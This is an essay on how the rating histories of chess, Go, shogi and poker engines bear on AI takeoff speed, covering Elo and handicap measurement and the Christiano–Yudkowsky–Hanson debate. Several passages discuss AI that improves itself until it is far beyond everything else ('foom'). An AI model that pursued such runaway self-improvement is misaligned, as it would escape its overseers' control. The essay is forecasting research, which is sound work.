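# What the rating histories of game engines show about the speed of crossing human level

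## How playing strength is measured

Computer programs have played chess, Go, shogi and poker against people for decades, and in all four games they have gone from weak amateur play to beating the world's best players. (In Go, two players place black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory; shogi is a Japanese relative of chess.) Federations, clubs and hobbyists kept scores for much of that time, so we can roughly date when programs first played like beginners, like masters and like world champions. The crossing time is the number of years between programs first reaching one stated human level and first reaching a higher one.

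People who forecast AI care about how quickly game programs crossed human level because few other skills have so long a record of machines approaching human performance and then surpassing it. If programs went quickly from ordinary to unbeatable play, general AI might do the same. But how quick the crossing appears depends a good deal on how playing strength is measured, which differs among chess, Go and poker.

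### The Elo formula

A chess player's strength is an Elo rating, a number from a system that Arpad Elo designed for the US Chess Federation and that FIDE, the world federation, adopted in the early 1970s. The computer scientist Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, boils the system down to one axiom: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given share of the points over a series of games. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. In the usual form,

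expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. Equal players expect 0.5. At d = 200 the power of ten is about 0.316, so the stronger player expects 1/1.316, or 76 points from 100 games. At d = 400 it is 0.1, and the expectation rises to 1/1.1, or 91 points. Another way to put it is that every 400 points of rating multiply the ratio of points won to points lost by ten. The official tables of FIDE (2023) agree at 200 points and give 92 instead of 91 at 400.

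After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. With K at 10, a player gains 2.4 points for beating someone rated 200 points lower and drops 7.6 for losing to them.

The formula works poorly at the extremes. A player who wins every game could be 600 points better than the opposition or 2,000 points better, and FIDE's table assigns a notional 800. The blog post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports a match in which Stockfish, a leading open-source engine (chess-playing program), won all 1,000 games played overnight against Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s. The gap is clearly large, but its size can't be determined from that result. The usual remedy is to link distant players through intermediate ones and add up the gaps, which assumes that the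 gaps are additive.

Chess ratings may also have a ceiling. Regan points out that if today's best engine can draw some games against any opponent, even a perfect player can be rated only a limited amount above it. If the engine drew one game in ten against perfect play and lost the rest, it would average 0.05 points per game, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 510 points. No opponent could get further ahead than that by playing it. A flattening curve of chess ratings could therefore mean that ratings are approaching this ceiling, even if the technology is improving as fast as before.

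### Ratings belong to a pool

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings. Adding 500 points to everyone in a group of players who play one another would leave every prediction unchanged, so the absolute numbers are a convention of that group, or pool. FIDE calls its scale arbitrary and has reset part of it. It published a proposal to give players near 1000 almost 400 extra points and players near 2000 almost none, and under the regulations in force since March 2024 it lists nobody below 1400.

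Engines mostly play other engines. The best-known long-running rating list comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which tests programs against each other on standard hardware. Regan notes that these games do not connect to the human rating system, and that notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions number only in the low hundreds over forty years. With so little data linking the two scales, the SSDF has had to adjust its ratings by hand. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, it lowered its whole list several times between 1985 and 1989 and by another 100 points in 2000, because the top programs were rated too high compared with humans. The cuts total roughly 280 points.

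Raising or lowering every rating on the list by the same amount may not be enough. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the list put the top programs too high and the bottom ones too low, because programs share the same main strengths, such as short-range tactics and tuned opening books. A program that calculates slightly further than a similar rival beats it repeatedly. The same extra calculation may matter less against a human, whose strengths lie elsewhere.

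The distortion should be worst when an engine plays its own earlier versions. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish gained 631 points between versions 3 and 13 in the developers' self-testing, but only 379 on a list of many different engines. Under the rating formula, these gaps correspond to expected scores of 97% and 90%. Self-play is still a sensible way for developers to check whether a change helps, since it magnifies small differences. But it overstates how far engines have moved on the human scale, here by two thirds if the mixed list is right, and that list may also be distorted because it contains only engines.

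Absolute ratings from different lists are not directly comparable. At the end of November 2025, CCRL (2025), a group of volunteer testers, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 4081 on its list for Fischer Random, a form of chess with shuffled starting positions. The Computer Chess Index (2026) gives the same version three ratings, from 3524 to 3646, but the gap of more than 400 points does not measure a difference in skill.

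### Ranks and stones in Go

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) describes how Go players are ranked. Beginners start at 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu as they improve, then move up through the amateur dan grades from 1 to about 7. Professionals have a separate dan scale that goes up to 9. The top grades are closer together in strength than the lower ones.

Handicap games link amateur Go ranks to results on the board. The weaker player takes Black and places roughly one stone for each rank of difference before White's first move, which should make the game even. A 5 kyu player gets four stones from a 1 kyu player. A program that wins half its games against a 6 dan amateur while taking four stones therefore plays at about 2 dan. The website computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* charts programs from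 public games of this kind. It acknowledges that the data are weak, since the hardware ranges from two-core laptops in 2014 to the 1,202 processors that DeepMind's AlphaGo used in October 2015.

Handicaps, unlike Elo ratings, still give information when one side would win every even game. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, took two stones against the open-source engine KataGo and won two games out of three, the last by 11.5 points. The Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed about the match in Lantz's *go lives*, values two stones at about 18.5 points at the start of the game. With two stones, then, the best human was a match for KataGo, but the playing conditions matter to that result. Some of KataGo's features for handicap play were turned down, and the Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that Shin had five hours for the deciding game, while the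 engine had 20 seconds a move. Morse says that in casual games at a minute a move, another strong engine, FineArt, gives professionals two stones and wins about nine times in ten.

### Win rates in poker

Poker has no common rating and no equivalent of Go's handicap stones. A player can play a hand correctly and still lose it, and how much a player wins matters as much as whether they win. Researchers therefore report an average win rate in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb/g). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and a game here is a single deal. In two-player poker, someone who folds every hand alternates between paying the big blind and the small blind, which is half as large, and so loses an average of 750 mbb/g.

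Luck makes the error bars on such a figure wide. Suppose the result of a single game has a standard deviation of ten big blinds, or 10,000 mbb. The uncertainty of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of games, so after 10,000 games the standard error is still 100 mbb/g and a 95% interval extends about 200 mbb/g either way. A program that is ahead by 150 mbb/g after that many games might be no better than its opponent. Narrowing the interval to 20 mbb/g either way takes about a million games, far more than a person can play in a match.

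A win rate also depends on the particular opponent, even more than an Elo rating depends on its pool of players. Lantz observes that perfect poker, meaning play that no one can exploit, wins less money from a bad player than it could. A program could therefore be harder to beat than a cruder one and still win less from a weak opponent.

### Four human levels, and two dates for the last

Comparing games requires skill levels that mean roughly the same thing in each. In chess, the ratings for the lower levels are partly conventional. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses 800 as a beginner's rating, while Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* suggests around 1000 for a beginner and 1800 for a strong club player. Regan gives 2200 as the informal threshold for a master and 2500 as the requirement for a grandmaster.

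| Level | Chess (Elo) | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | about 800 | 30 kyu |
| Strong amateur | about 1800 | amateur dan grades |
| Master or professional | 2200 (grandmaster: 2500) | professional dan grades |
| World champion | best player of the day; the record is 2882 | top-ranked professional |

Shogi also has kyu and dan grades, with professionals starting at 4 dan. In poker, the levels depend on whether the opponents are amateurs, professionals, or the few professionals whom their peers regard as the best.

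Any crossing time depends heavily on the starting level. In chess, going from a rating of 800 to the human record of 2882 takes 2,082 points, while going from master level to the record takes only about a third of that.

The ambiguity in "world champion" matters more. A program might reach that level on the day it first wins a match against the reigning champion, or only once it is reliably stronger than every human. In chess the match win came in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. Kasparov would have won the match if he had won one of the games he lost. Regan has also rated both sides solely on the quality of their moves, as judged by a later engine, and gets overlapping ranges of 2850 ± 190 for Deep Blue and 2585 ± 260 for Kasparov.

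AI Impacts uses the SSDF rating list to date sustained superiority over humans. Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on that list in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's win, which put it above both Kasparov's peak of 2851 and the later human record. AI Impacts dates beginner-level play to 1957, so the crossing took 40 years if it ended with the match and 49 if it ended with Rybka's rating. AI Impacts has also used the earlier end date, as its *Historic trends in chess AI* says that chess AI became superhuman with the 1997 match. The rating date is also uncertain. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, another analysis of SSDF ratings, has Shredder 9 passing human levels in 2005. The SSDF ratings were also cut by 100 points in 2000, and without that cut a program now listed at 2752 would have stood at 2852, above Kasparov's peak.

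In Go the two dates nearly coincide. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in May 2017, and by October a newer version was beating the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half. This estimate relies on a match between two versions of one program, and such matches exaggerate differences in strength. But the conclusion holds even if the gap is reduced in the same proportion as Stockfish's, because the May version would then need to win about 22% of its games against Ke Jie, and it had won all three.

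### Hardware, search and learning

A program can get stronger in three ways. Faster hardware lets it examine more positions in the time allowed. Better search, which means looking through possible continuations before choosing a move, lets it use that time on the lines that matter. Learning from data or from games against itself improves its judgement, for instance by tuning the evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead.

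### What "takeoff speed" means

Forecasters hope to learn about takeoff speed from the game records. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes two senses of the term. Capabilities takeoff speed is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and surpasses human intelligence. Davidson mostly measures it as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to transforming it, for example by raising economic growth about tenfold. Capabilities takeoff could be fast and impact takeoff slow, because regulation could hold back the impact of very capable systems for decades.

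The best-known test of takeoff speed, from AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is based on impact. It counts takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Takeoff would be fast if growth stayed near 3% a year until output suddenly doubled in a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than modern growth. Davidson adapts the test by using the ratio between successive doubling times, where four or more is fast and two or less is slow. The five doublings of world output since 1913 all had ratios below two.

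Here, as in Christiano's definition, whether a takeoff is "slow" depends mainly on whether an intermediate stage comes first, not on how long it takes. In Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarises it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a fast one minutes to days. The essay *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* complains that people confuse the two definitions. The distinction also applies to games, where a rating curve measures only capabilities. An engine that gained 200 Elo every year would show no jump on a graph, yet it would go from a strong club player's 1800 to the human record in under five and a half years.

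## Two readings of the record: a slow crossing and a sudden one

People who study game records disagree about what the records imply for AI. Some see a slow crossing and argue that general AI should also take years to pass through the human range, because engines needed decades to get from beginner to champion and improved fairly steadily the whole way. Others see a sudden crossing, because programs can go from good to best in the world in months, and they think the decades at the bottom of the scale hardly matter.

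The argument is older than AlphaGo. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the dangers of AI, on a blog. According to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop over decades, as industrial technology did, with each invention building on the last. Yudkowsky expected the step from human-like AI to unimaginably superintelligent AI to take between a few hours and a few years. Christiano later took up the gradual side, though he still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

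### The case for a slow crossing

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), published about two years before AlphaGo's first matches, estimated how fast game programs had been improving. Chess programs had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades. Chess progress had been smooth from year to year since the 1960s, except in the last five years of the data. At 50 points a year, crossing the 2,082 points between a beginner and the human record would take about 42 years, which is close to the time it actually took.

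Grace wanted to know how quickly AI might improve once AI does the research. If algorithms reliably take six months to five years to become twice as good, an explosive improvement in AI might take about that long too. It could also go faster, since superhuman researchers would be more productive and would attract more investment. But Grace expects easily measured skills to improve faster than others, so a game rating may overstate the usual pace of progress.

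AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* also covers checkers and the quiz show Jeopardy. A checkers program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever 42 years later, in 1994. IBM's Watson took only two or three years to go from the lower end of champion level at Jeopardy to beating Ken Jennings in 2011. AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole human range in Jeopardy would have taken at least a decade, but nobody measured the lower part. The chess chart on the same page is also weaker evidence than it looks, because its source dates from before 1993 and the last stretch of the curve is a projection, though the projection turned out roughly right.

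Some skills took years rather than decades. AI Impacts (2020) lists image classification as going from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years. Like Watson's rise, this covers only the upper part of the range, which is the part the sudden reading is about.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that progress should be smooth because it is easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than to do the thing itself. If many people want the thing, somebody will build the worse version first. So before an AI that transforms the world, there should be a slightly less capable one that already has very large effects. Hanson expected smooth progress for different reasons. He doubted that any single idea about how to design a mind would matter much compared with accumulated knowledge of each field and the specialised components built by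 a whole market of companies. A lone laboratory could then hardly pull far ahead of everyone else.

Christiano accepts that jumps happen. In an online conversation with Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra in September 2021, he said that fast local progress turns up most often where few people have been paying attention. In Go, for example, hardly anyone had invested in better programs before DeepMind put far more engineering into its first AlphaGo than any earlier Go program had received. If that explains the jump, heavily funded fields should produce few jumps. The explanation is reasonable but hard to check because, as Grace notes, effort is much harder to measure than results. Even when a chess program belongs to one person, nobody knows how many hours went into it or how many of the ideas came from other people.

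### The case for a sudden one

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Soon afterwards, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that in two years Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so superhuman that their developers were losing interest. "Foom" is his word for an AI that rapidly improves itself until it is far beyond everything else. The result in Go looked like foom even though no AI had improved itself in this way and DeepMind had only improved and simplified the program's design.

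AlphaGo Zero was also relevant to Hanson's argument. It reached a superhuman level after three days of self-play, without needing the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries or a market of specialised components. Hanson answered that computing already had many simple, powerful tools and that AlphaGo Zero was another, whereas broad abilities seem to need complicated combinations of tools.

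Yudkowsky admits that he did not foresee AlphaGo, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". AlphaGo therefore supports his theory less than it would have if he had predicted it. It shows that a program can improve this fast in one domain, and people on both sides had to fit it into their views afterwards.

Even if the trend is steady, the rating formula accounts for some of the speed with which engines pass the best humans. An engine that scores 5% against the world champion has to gain about 1,020 Elo points to score 95%. At the 50 points a year seen in chess, that takes about 20 years. Christiano puts the rate in Go before AlphaGo at about 200 points a year, which would shorten it to about five years. A steady trend could therefore have taken Go programs from losing almost every game against the champion to winning almost every game in about five years. The two years that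 Yudkowsky describes were faster than that, but by less than a factor of ten.

A gradualist can usually answer an example like AlphaGo with a graph that makes it look less surprising, but Yudkowsky suspects that people choose such graphs in hindsight. When Christiano measured AlphaGo's lead over earlier programs in stones, Yudkowsky objected that Elo was the obvious measure and that someone might have hunted for a unit that made the past look predictable. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" for a fixed Elo difference, about 230 points in DeepMind's conversion, and that the graph predated AlphaGo. It did, since Grace had published the stone-a-year trend in 2013. But the choice of measure still mattered, because when Christiano redid the calculation in Elo, his estimate of how far DeepMind's best system was ahead of schedule rose from about five years to about ten.

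The same dispute arose over language models. OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a collection of text that researchers use to test how well a model predicts the next word. The writer Gwern, quoted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, objected that the score doesn't show when a model becomes useful. Alexander illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it rises from 5 to 15, someone publishes a minor paper. The year it rises from 66 to 200, it transforms society, although the growth rate is the same. Christiano responded by asking for a better measure. He is willing to predict gradual change in jobs done, money earned or any existing benchmark, but he is sceptical of a jump that nobody can say how to measure.

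Yudkowsky's deeper argument is about thresholds. In the comments on *Takeoff speeds* that he and Christiano published in 2021, he says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but not 10% of the human impact on the world. Christiano thinks evolution is a poor guide because it never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so those abilities could jump once selection began to favour them. He expects companies, by contrast, to be trying to make AI useful all along and to pick up easy improvements as they appear. Yudkowsky replies that evolution's luck is still evidence about minds. He argues that a small change to a brain adapted to a chimpanzee's life opened up a huge number of new abilities at once, and that AI developers might stumble on a similar change. After following the exchange, Alexander agreed with Christiano that the chimpanzee comparison should not carry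 much weight.

Self-improvement might create another threshold. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear pile, where each generation of neutrons produces the next and a very small difference in design determines whether the reaction dies out or runs away. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 more, practically none are left after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start. Alexander doubts that the comparison fits, because an AI's improvements do not disappear the way neutrons do. Any AI that can keep improving itself would get there eventually, and what matters is how long it takes.

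Christiano thinks one could plot how long any given AI would need to reach foom unaided, and he guesses that this time falls smoothly, perhaps halving each year. Yudkowsky doubts that a system like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would get there however long it ran. Cotra suggested that both men expect the time to drop from infinity to a finite number, but that Yudkowsky expects a small number and Christiano a large one that then shrinks. She also pointed out that Yudkowsky had allowed for a crossing of a couple of years, roughly what Christiano expects, if progress resembles scaling up AlphaGo. They disagree most sharply about a crossing of two hours, which Christiano rules out because an AI that needed two years would have come well before one that needed two hours.

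### Innovation or industry

Much of this depends on whether general AI will resemble an innovation or an industry. Yudkowsky framed it that way in the 2021 conversation, and Christiano agreed. An innovation here is a new device or idea that a few people make work, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane. An industry is a large field, such as semiconductors, where many firms spend heavily and performance improves gradually every year.

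Christiano holds that innovations rarely have big effects while they are new. The Wright Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, which is closely connected to why so few people had been working on flight. By the time an invention is important, it has attracted money and people and become an industry. He thinks deep learning has already gone through this. AlexNet, an image-recognition network, was a prototype that abruptly changed people's views, and by 2021 he considered the field "an absolutely stereotypical industry" whose progress was increasingly predictable. AlphaGo's large jump in skill fits this account because nobody had spent much on computer Go.

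The atomic bomb is the hardest case for his view, and he grants that it was more abrupt than almost anything else in the history of technology. But the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35% of the world's munitions spending. He estimates that nuclear weapons would have needed a few more years and a few tens of billions more before they gave significantly more destruction or deterrence for the money.

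Yudkowsky answers that plotting destruction per dollar across the whole arms industry can make the bomb look like business as usual, but that the graph would miss what was important about the bomb. He expects general AI to behave like an innovation that has little of its effect until it is complete. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower, and someone with 95% of the technology for a self-replicating artificial organism would not get even 10% of its effect. He also thinks regulation will keep the intermediate stages from showing up in economic output. A self-driving car that copes with 99% of road situations earns almost nothing if it isn't allowed on the road. World output could then stay on trend until an AI arrives that no longer needs the existing economy.

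The two views are hard to tell apart in advance because both predict steady growth for now. Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one thing to bet on, how soon AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought an early win was somewhat more likely than Christiano did, and he won the bet when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Alexander had written beforehand that such a result should move people only a little toward Yudkowsky's view.

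### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky argues in his essay *My Childhood Role Model* that if all humans are close together on the scale of possible minds, an AI that reaches the weakest of them should soon pass the strongest. He draws intelligence as a line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end, a much longer line than the one people tend to picture, which runs from the village idiot to Einstein. The two humans both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ by minor genetic tweaks at most, while the chimpanzee's brain is much further away in design. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) summarises the argument and adds other yardsticks, such as the number of neurons and the amount of evolutionary work. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* calls the picture the "Yudkowsky-Bostrom intelligence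 chart". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Yudkowsky in 2006 that the chart seemed wrong and that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

AI Impacts agrees with Hofstadter, at least about performance. It cites a 1957 study by Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. Game engines took decades to pass through the range of human players, which also suggests that human performance varies widely.

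AI Impacts then argues that differences in human ability are weak evidence of how hard brains are to improve. Every generation carries new harmful mutations, so people would vary in ability whether or not improvement was hard. Similarly, breaking a random part makes a machine worse but doesn't show how hard the machine was to design or would be to improve. Similar brains do not guarantee similar performance either, since runners have nearly identical bodies and the best are still several times faster over a mile than mediocre ones. If neither anatomy nor the spread of human scores can settle how much engineering progress separates weak human performance from strong, the most direct evidence available is how long machines took to cross that range.

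Even a short distance between brain designs could take years to cross if each step is difficult. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He added that this took less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. That is much less time than the game engines took, but much more than the hours or weeks he had once considered likely.

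The two sides often include different people in the human range. AI Impacts starts with beginners. Yudkowsky was struck that Go programs climbed from strong amateur, which he put at 5 dan, to the top professional grade in four years. A participant in an online forum discussion of takeoff argued that programs took decades to cross the human range in Go only if that range begins with people who do not play at all. By the participant's estimate, if everyone trained extensively, the median person might reach a few amateur dan, and only about ten stones would separate an unusually bad player from the best in the world.

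At Grace's rate of a stone a year, programs would take about 36 years to cross the 36 ranks from 30 kyu to 7 dan, and ten years to cross a range of ten stones. The two figures differ only because the ranges do. Ten years is still much longer than months, so the sudden reading requires either an even narrower range or a burst of progress well above the trend.

Computing power could provide such a burst. The same forum participant guessed that around the strength of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, each doubling of the neural network's size adds about one stone. At that rate, gaining ten stones would take ten doublings, or a network roughly 1,000 times larger. A developer who had been spending very little could scale up that far quickly, and their program might go from the level of the median trained human to that of the best within a year. The participant doubts that general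 AI will follow that pattern, because by the time it reaches average human ability, companies will already be spending too much to increase their effort many times over.

### Where the readings part

Few people dispute the chess dates. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he had no strong opinion about what the chess trend should look like and remembered nobody being surprised by it. People disagree about which part of each crossing to time, and whether the last part was as slow in other games as it was in chess.

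AlphaGo is more contentious, although both sides agree that it was ahead of its time. A lead of some years could be a break in the trend, or a neglected problem catching up once someone funded the work. Which is right depends on what drove the gains. If engines improved mainly because of faster hardware and bigger budgets, a sudden crossing requires a sudden rise in spending, which outsiders can usually see. If the gains came mainly from better ideas, a small group might produce a jump without much warning.

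Another open question is whether progress in AI speeds up further progress. Christiano imagines that once AI takes over the work of improving AI, its output will double about once a year for several years, then in six months, then in three. Yudkowsky expects a much sharper change. AI Impacts acknowledges that past crossing times are a weaker guide to the future if AI starts to improve itself, so it is worth asking whether stronger engines have ever sped up the development of the next ones.

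Even a complete account of the games would not show how closely they resemble general ability. AI Impacts warns that its best-documented cases are nearly all board games, and that the human range may be narrower elsewhere. Hanson doubts that we can infer much about skills as broad as the world economy from success with one simple tool. Yudkowsky thinks game engines lack the generality that let humans pull far ahead of chimpanzees, so he expects general AI to improve faster than the engines did.

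## Chess: from beginner to world champion

Chess has the longest rating history of any game, and few people dispute its main dates, but the evidence behind them is uneven. The earliest ratings come from unsourced charts, and those from the 1980s are based on a small number of tournament games. Since 2000, nearly all the data have come from engines playing other engines.

### From the first programs to master strength

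The Bernstein program of about 1957 was the first complete chess program for a computer. AI Impacts gives it a rating of about 800, based on a chart that Moravec (1998) printed in *ROBOT*, apparently without giving a source. Another unsourced chart, by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. AI Impacts preferred Moravec's chart because he seemed more reliable and because the later start gives a shorter crossing of the human range, so 1957 is the latest plausible date for machines entering that range. Machines seem to have spent almost no time below it, since the first complete program already played like a human beginner.

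Other histories also draw on Moravec's chart. The compilation of early ratings that Grace reprints takes many of its machines, from MacHack in 1970 to Deep Blue, from the same page of his book. If two histories of early computer chess agree, it may therefore be because both use Moravec's estimate.

From the late 1970s there are games between programs and rated people. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master later rated 2380, bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978, when the program Chess 4.7 scored only 1.5 points against him. In 1989 the machine Deep Thought beat him 4–0. Levy may have been playing worse by then, but the two matches offer a rare comparison of machines eleven years apart against the same person.

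According to Regan, in the early 1980s Belle and Cray Blitz became the first programs rated above 2200, the informal threshold for a master. Their ratings were provisional, the US federation's term for ratings based on 25 games or fewer. A test that Ivan Bratko and Daniel Kopec devised at about the same time offers some support for that date. They gave 24 positions to programs and to people in six rating bands, from below 1600 to above 2400. Their chart of ratings put Belle at 2150, Chess 4.9 at 2050 and the other programs at 1900 or less, and the test scores broadly agreed with it. The samples were small, but the date for reaching master level is unlikely to be wrong by more than a few years.

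### Grandmasters and the world champion

In 1988, HiTech, which Hans Berliner built at Carnegie Mellon University, became the first machine to pass 2400, the rating FIDE requires of an International Master. Another group at the same university, which included Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, separately built Deep Thought. It was the first machine to beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in a regular tournament game, and it earned a rating of 2552. Programs took about 25 years to go from beginner to master, but only about five more to reach grandmaster.

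Deep Blue, Deep Thought's successor at IBM, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996. IBM upgraded it heavily, and in May 1997 it won the rematch 3.5–2.5. Under the rating formula, the first score corresponds to a rating about 120 points below Kasparov's and the second to a rating about 58 points above his. Each match had only six games, far too few to tell how much of that difference was luck.

A long match also favours the machine. In *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, Sonas (2003) found that computers did better against a human opponent as a match went on, but about equally well at the start and end of tournaments. He thought fatigue was the most likely cause. Kasparov lost the sixth and last game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, so the computer may have won slightly before machines could match a fresh world champion.

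### Checking the 49 years

AI Impacts dates the end of the crossing to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list, 49 years after the 1957 start. For the start, 1957 is fairly safe as a latest date. The end date depends on how well the Swedish list matched human ratings, and few games connected the two. According to a statement by the list's chairman that Sonas reprints, the level of the whole list from 1991 to 2000 was based on 337 tournament games against Swedish players, all played from 1987 to 1991. In 2000 the testers compared the list with about 100 newer games against humans, whose average rating was below 2400, and lowered it by 100 points. Rybka's 2902 also depended on the next six years of games between engines.

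Sonas thought the list had started drifting upward again. By late 2003 the best programs on it were rated about 200 points higher than the best of three years earlier, but the top computers' performance rating against humans had risen only 62 points, from 2647 in 1998–2000 to 2709 in 2001–2003. That gain came from better results against weaker players, since people rated above 2550 did as well against computers as they had five years before.

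These figures put rough bounds on the date. Without the rating cut made in 2000, the leading program of 2002, Deep Fritz 7.0, would have been rated 2859, passing Kasparov's peak of 2851 four years before Rybka did. If programs had instead kept gaining only 62 points every three years against humans, they would have reached 2851 in about 2009. By these estimates, the crossing from 1957 would have taken between 45 and 52 years.

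Matches against the best players narrow this down. By late 2003, Sonas counted seven drawn matches in a row between top humans and top computers. Vladimir Kramnik had drawn 4–4 with Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew with two different programs in 2003. Regan's table of events then shows computers winning, with Hydra beating the grandmaster Michael Adams 5.5–0.5 in 2005 and Deep Fritz beating Kramnik, then world champion, 4–2 in 2006. These results do not depend on the Swedish list, and they point to the same year or the one before. AI Impacts' figure holds up well as the date when an ordinary computer could beat any human, though the best machines may have reached that level sooner.

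### The best machines and the home computers

The table shows when two histories of chess strength passed the same levels. One follows the strongest machine of each period, whatever it cost. The other follows the year-end leaders of the Swedish list, which covers programs tested on hardware that a hobbyist could own. Its leader at the end of 1984 was the Novag Super Constellation, a chess computer with a 4 MHz processor and a rating of 1631. The 1976 date in the table assumes a steady climb from 800 in 1957 to 2200 in 1983.

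| Level | Best machine of any kind | Leader of the Swedish list |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 (strong club player) | about 1976 | 1985 |
| 2200 (master) | early 1980s | 1993 |
| 2400 (International Master) | 1988, HiTech | 1997 |
| 2552 (Deep Thought's rating) | 1988, Deep Thought | 1999 |
| World champion | 1997, by match | 2006, by rating |

Home computers were nine to eleven years behind at every level. An error of 100 points in the Swedish ratings would move a date in the right-hand column by about two years, which would not close the gap.

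The lead came from hardware. Most of the strongest machines from Belle to Deep Blue had circuits built to generate and score chess moves, and Cray Blitz ran on a supercomputer. Moravec, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), estimated that Deep Blue's chips were equivalent to a general-purpose computer executing three trillion instructions a second. The leading program on the Swedish list in 1997 ran on a 200 MHz Pentium, which could execute a few hundred million. Later, 64-bit processors removed much of the advantage of special circuits, because a chessboard has 64 squares and a program can store the positions of all the white rooks, for example, in one 64-bit number. Regan notes that championship-quality play reached off-the-shelf computers soon after Deep Blue retired.

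This lag is about as long as the gap between the two dates for "world champion" because the 1997 date is for a specialized machine and the 2006 date is for a home computer. AI Impacts' 49-year span therefore starts with the best machine in the world and ends with an ordinary one, which makes the last part look slower than it was in either series.

| Stretch (years) | Best machines, to the 1997 match | Best machines, then Rybka's 2006 rating | Home computers only |
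|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner to master | about 26 | about 26 | no data |
| Master to grandmaster | about 5 | about 5 | 6 |
| Grandmaster to champion | 9 | 18 | 7 |
| Master to champion | about 14 | about 23 | 13 |
| Beginner to champion | 40 | 49 | no data |

In either series, chess engines took 13 or 14 years to go from master to champion, including seven to nine years from grandmaster to champion. That is about a third of the time they took to cross the whole scale. The crossing therefore took more than a decade even without the decades at the bottom of the scale, which people who consider it sudden say hardly matter.

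The average speeds of the two series are similar as well. If we credit Deep Blue with Kasparov's peak rating, the best machines gained 2,051 points in the 40 years from 1957, or about 51 a year. The leaders of the Swedish list gained 58 a year from 1984 to 2006. The best machines gained about 54 a year up to master level, 70 a year from there to Deep Thought, and 33 a year from Deep Thought to Deep Blue. Coles got about 40 a year from 1960 using his own chart. These figures rest on many small samples and engine-only games, so the differences between them probably mean little.

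### Rating machines by their moves

Regan's own method provides a check that uses neither the Swedish list nor game results. He had the engine Rybka 3 score essentially every legal move in each position, then compared the player's move with the alternatives. A model fitted to thousands of games by people rated 1600 to 2700 converts the pattern of errors into a rating. He leaves out the first eight moves of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side is more than three pawns ahead. Some of his estimates follow, with error bars of two standard deviations.

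| Year | Machine | Rating from its moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | 2120 ± 490 |
| 1983 | Belle | 2180 ± 300 |
| 1988 | HiTech | 2495 ± 270 |
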